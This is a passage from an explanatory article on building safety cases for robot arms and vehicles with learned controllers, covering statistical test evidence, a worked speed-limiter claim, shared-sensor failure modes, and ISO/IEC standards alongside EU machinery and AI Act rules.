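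An assessor could also object to the passes. The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on every mission, but the test results give only an average. A vehicle that averages 15.5 steps could still spend 60 steps there on some missions. The evidence for the first requirement is also uncertain, because with 500 trials the 95% interval around 60.8% runs from about 56% to 65%, which includes rates below the required 60%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 60% would take about 10,000 trials at that success rate. For the same reason, the 57.6% result does not prove that the rate near the obstacle is below 60%.

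The published formulas also contain two apparent slips. The reward subtracts a penalty of −10 for a collision, so a collision would add ten points, and the formal requirement for reaching the goal uses the code for a collision. The results suggest that the software was correct, but an assessor would have to compare the formulas with the source code.

Imrie and colleagues also mention a safety case for a learned component on a real vehicle, the Quanser QCar. Its developers applied only three stages of AMLAS, after they had built the component.

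### One claim for an arm

Suppose an arm handles the four objects in the earlier speed-limit example: a plastic pellet, an oily steel block, a glass flask and a cut metal strip. The strip is the worst case, with a limit of 0.09 metres per second. The claim is that no link of the arm and no part of its load moves faster than that.

A limiter written in ordinary software keeps every commanded speed at or below 0.06 m/s. A separate monitor triggers braking if the measured speed exceeds 0.07 m/s. If the motors can accelerate the arm at no more than 1 m/s² and braking starts within 20 milliseconds, the speed can rise by at most another 0.02 m/s, to 0.09 m/s.

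| Step | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The list covers every object the arm could pick up | Parts list, inspection of the tray, a slow first lift that checks weight | A needle, or a longer strip, in the tray |
| 0.09 m/s is safe for every object on the list | Injury thresholds, grip calculations, collision tests in the worst pose | A sharper edge than the one tested |
| The limiter keeps every command at or below 0.06 m/s | A short proof, code review, tests with extreme commands | A wrong lever arm, or a command that bypasses the limiter |
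| The monitor stops the arm before it exceeds 0.09 m/s | Measured acceleration and reaction time, tests with deliberate faults | A sensor that reads too low, or a delay longer than 20 milliseconds |

The proof for the limiter uses the bound explained earlier, that no point on the arm or its load can move faster than $s$, the sum of each joint's speed multiplied by its lever arm. Whenever $s$ exceeds the cap $c$, the limiter multiplies every joint speed by $c/s$, which reduces the sum to exactly $c$. This holds for any joint speeds the policy commands.

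The code review still matters because a faulty calculation can produce the special value "not a number" (NaN). In standard computer arithmetic, testing whether NaN exceeds the cap always returns false, so a limiter that relies only on that test would pass the command on. The code therefore has to reject NaN explicitly.

The safety case should also include evidence about the policy, such as how often the limiter intervenes and whether the arm still finishes its work at the lower speed. The speed claim does not depend on this evidence, because even if all these results were wrong, the arm would still keep to the limit, though it would be slow or useless.

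### Why the limiter makes a stronger case

If the safety claim rested on the policy, engineers would have to show by testing that the policy almost never commands too high a speed. A safety function can qualify for the reliability level that the robot standard usually requires if it fails dangerously less than once in about 2.3 million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a policy meets that rate, engineers would have to run it for about 6.9 million hours without a dangerous event, which would take nearly 800 years on one arm. They would have to start the test again if they retrained the policy.

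For the limiter and monitor, engineers can calculate the rate from the known failure rates of the electronic parts and from how reliably the system detects its own faults. This calculation covers parts that break but not design mistakes, such as entering a lever arm as 0.5 metres instead of 0.9. A reviewer can find that mistake by comparing six numbers with a drawing of the arm, but cannot find the equivalent mistake among a billion network weights.

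With a limiter, the first two steps are the weakest. The safety case now depends on the list of objects and the injury thresholds, neither of which involves machine learning.

### Requirements that depend on the policy

A limiter cannot enforce every requirement. The York team's list begins with classifying objects correctly and putting them in the right place, and a speed limit does not stop an arm from putting waste in the wrong container. In the vehicle example, a shield could have reduced collisions, but it could not have made the vehicle find its goal more often.

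Engineers can sometimes move part of such a requirement out of the policy. They could put a scale and a radiation detector at the opening of each container, with a shutter that opens only when the readings match. This would keep a uranium pellet out of the container for plastic ones even if the policy could not tell them apart. The shutter also needs a fallback, because the arm has to hold a rejected object or put it somewhere else. Bragg and Habli warn that excessive safety constraints can reduce overall safety.

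If two kinds of waste differ only in appearance, the check requires a camera and probably a second learned model. The evidence for correct sorting is then statistical, so the team must complete all six stages of AMLAS-RL and run enough trials to support the error rate it claims. A single safety case can therefore include a speed claim that holds for any policy, along with a sorting claim limited to the policy that was tested.

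### Two safeguards that share a camera

A second check can make a sorting claim much stronger, but only if it catches the policy's actual errors. If $A$ is an error by the policy and $B$ is a miss by the check, then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose the policy misclassifies 1% of objects, and the checking software misses 2% of the errors engineers insert in tests with clear images. Multiplying these rates gives one undetected error in 5,000 objects.

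Now suppose that both use the same camera, and that dust on its lens causes half of the policy's errors. The check receives the same blurred image and misses all of these errors. The arm then makes an undetected error with about one object in 200, which is 25 times the calculated rate. Both measurements were correct, but the second came from the wrong images. Engineers should instead measure $P(B \mid A)$ directly by running the check on cases where the policy failed.

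Detectors that use the policy's own compressed images, as FIPER does, share the policy's first layers as well as its camera. If those layers discard the difference between two objects, the detector cannot recover it. A scale or a force sensor fails for different reasons, so it is usually a better second safeguard than another camera-based model.

The speed claim has a similar weak point. If the motor controller and the monitor read the same joint sensor and it sticks at zero, the controller keeps pushing because the joint appears not to move. The monitor also reads zero and does nothing. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor, or a check that compares the shared sensor's reading with another measurement, such as the motor's position.

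Different pieces of evidence can also share a weakness. In the vehicle example, the verification team was separate from the developers but used the same simulator. Imrie and colleagues assume that this simulator models the vehicle perfectly. If it had modelled wheel grip incorrectly, the same error would have affected training, internal tests, verification and model checking.

### What the voluntary standards cover

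Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. ISO's current robot standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot itself, which it treats as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 (2025) covers the robot's integration into a working application.

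Part 1 also has a clause on detecting failures in safety functions. It relies on established functional-safety standards, which cover the reliability of control systems that protect people. There is no mention of machine learning in its clause titles or required references. It therefore suits the limiter and monitor well, but engineers cannot use it to determine how many trials a policy needs, how realistic a simulator must be, or which tests to repeat after retraining. Like Part 2, it excludes nuclear environments.

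ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) addresses part of this gap. It distinguishes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The worked speed claim falls under the second use. A learned detector that stops the arm when a person approaches would fall under the first, and would need much more evidence. The document is a technical report that describes methods and risks, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it.

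Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, lists the same three uses and says engineers should apply the requirements together with existing functional-safety standards. The part with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

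### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is binding and will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly paper. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) writes that machinery entering the EU market must comply with the old directive until then. The new regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, but not in England, where Sellafield is.

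Several of its safety requirements bear directly on a robot arm, whether or not its controller is learned. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires that:

- no piece held by the machine falls or flies out when the power fails;
- a protective device stops the moving parts, or prevents them from starting, if one of its components fails;
- an emergency stop is a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them.

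A gripper that opens when it loses power would break the first of these rules. A camera-based protective device would have to stop the arm if the camera failed. This is easy to arrange when the image goes blank, but much harder when the lens is dusty.

Manufacturers can assess the compliance of most machines themselves, and Annex I lists the exceptions. For products in Part A of the annex, manufacturers have to involve a notified body, according to the minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which brings together the Commission and national authorities. A notified body is an independent organisation that a government has approved to assess products. Part A includes safety components that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. For built-in systems, the notified body assesses only the learned system, not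 the whole machine, according to the *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* of the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery (2026).

It is unclear whether a policy that stops learning before deployment counts as self-evolving. Intertek (2025), a certification firm, argues that it does, because the risk comes from learned behaviour and not only from learning during use. The Commission is preparing a legally non-binding guide to the regulation, but its editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

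The answer matters less for an arm built like the worked example. An ordinary limiter and monitor perform all of its safety functions, so this entry in Part A would probably not apply to the learned policy. An arm that relied on a learned detector to stop for people would be a much clearer candidate for outside assessment.

If the Commission lists a standard as harmonised, a manufacturer who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. In April 2026, the Commission was still preparing its first list of harmonised standards for the new regulation.

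### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The EU AI Act originally applied its requirements for high-risk AI directly to machinery, alongside the machinery rules. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed this on 27 July 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate assessments of the AI component and the machine.

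Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the main parts of the AI Act that still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery are the rules for classifying it and for testing it in real conditions. The Commission must use delegated acts to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, record-keeping and incident reporting. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use those adopted under the AI Act.

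AI in a machine counts as high-risk if the law requires outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the machine itself. The amendment excludes systems used only for purposes such as automation, convenience or quality control, unless safety is involved. But any system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component. It is unclear from the text whether to judge that danger with the arm's limiter working or without it. A policy could plainly injure someone without the limiter, but might only work slowly if a sound limiter is in place. Even then, a sorting error could expose a worker to radiation.

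Older guidance can be out of date. For example, the notified bodies' May 2026 collection still includes a sheet under which they check machinery directly against the AI Act's requirements, which was correct only before the amendment.

From January 2027 until the delegated acts apply, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply in full to a robot arm with a learned controller, but without the detailed rules for AI. EUROGIP notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the delegated acts contain.
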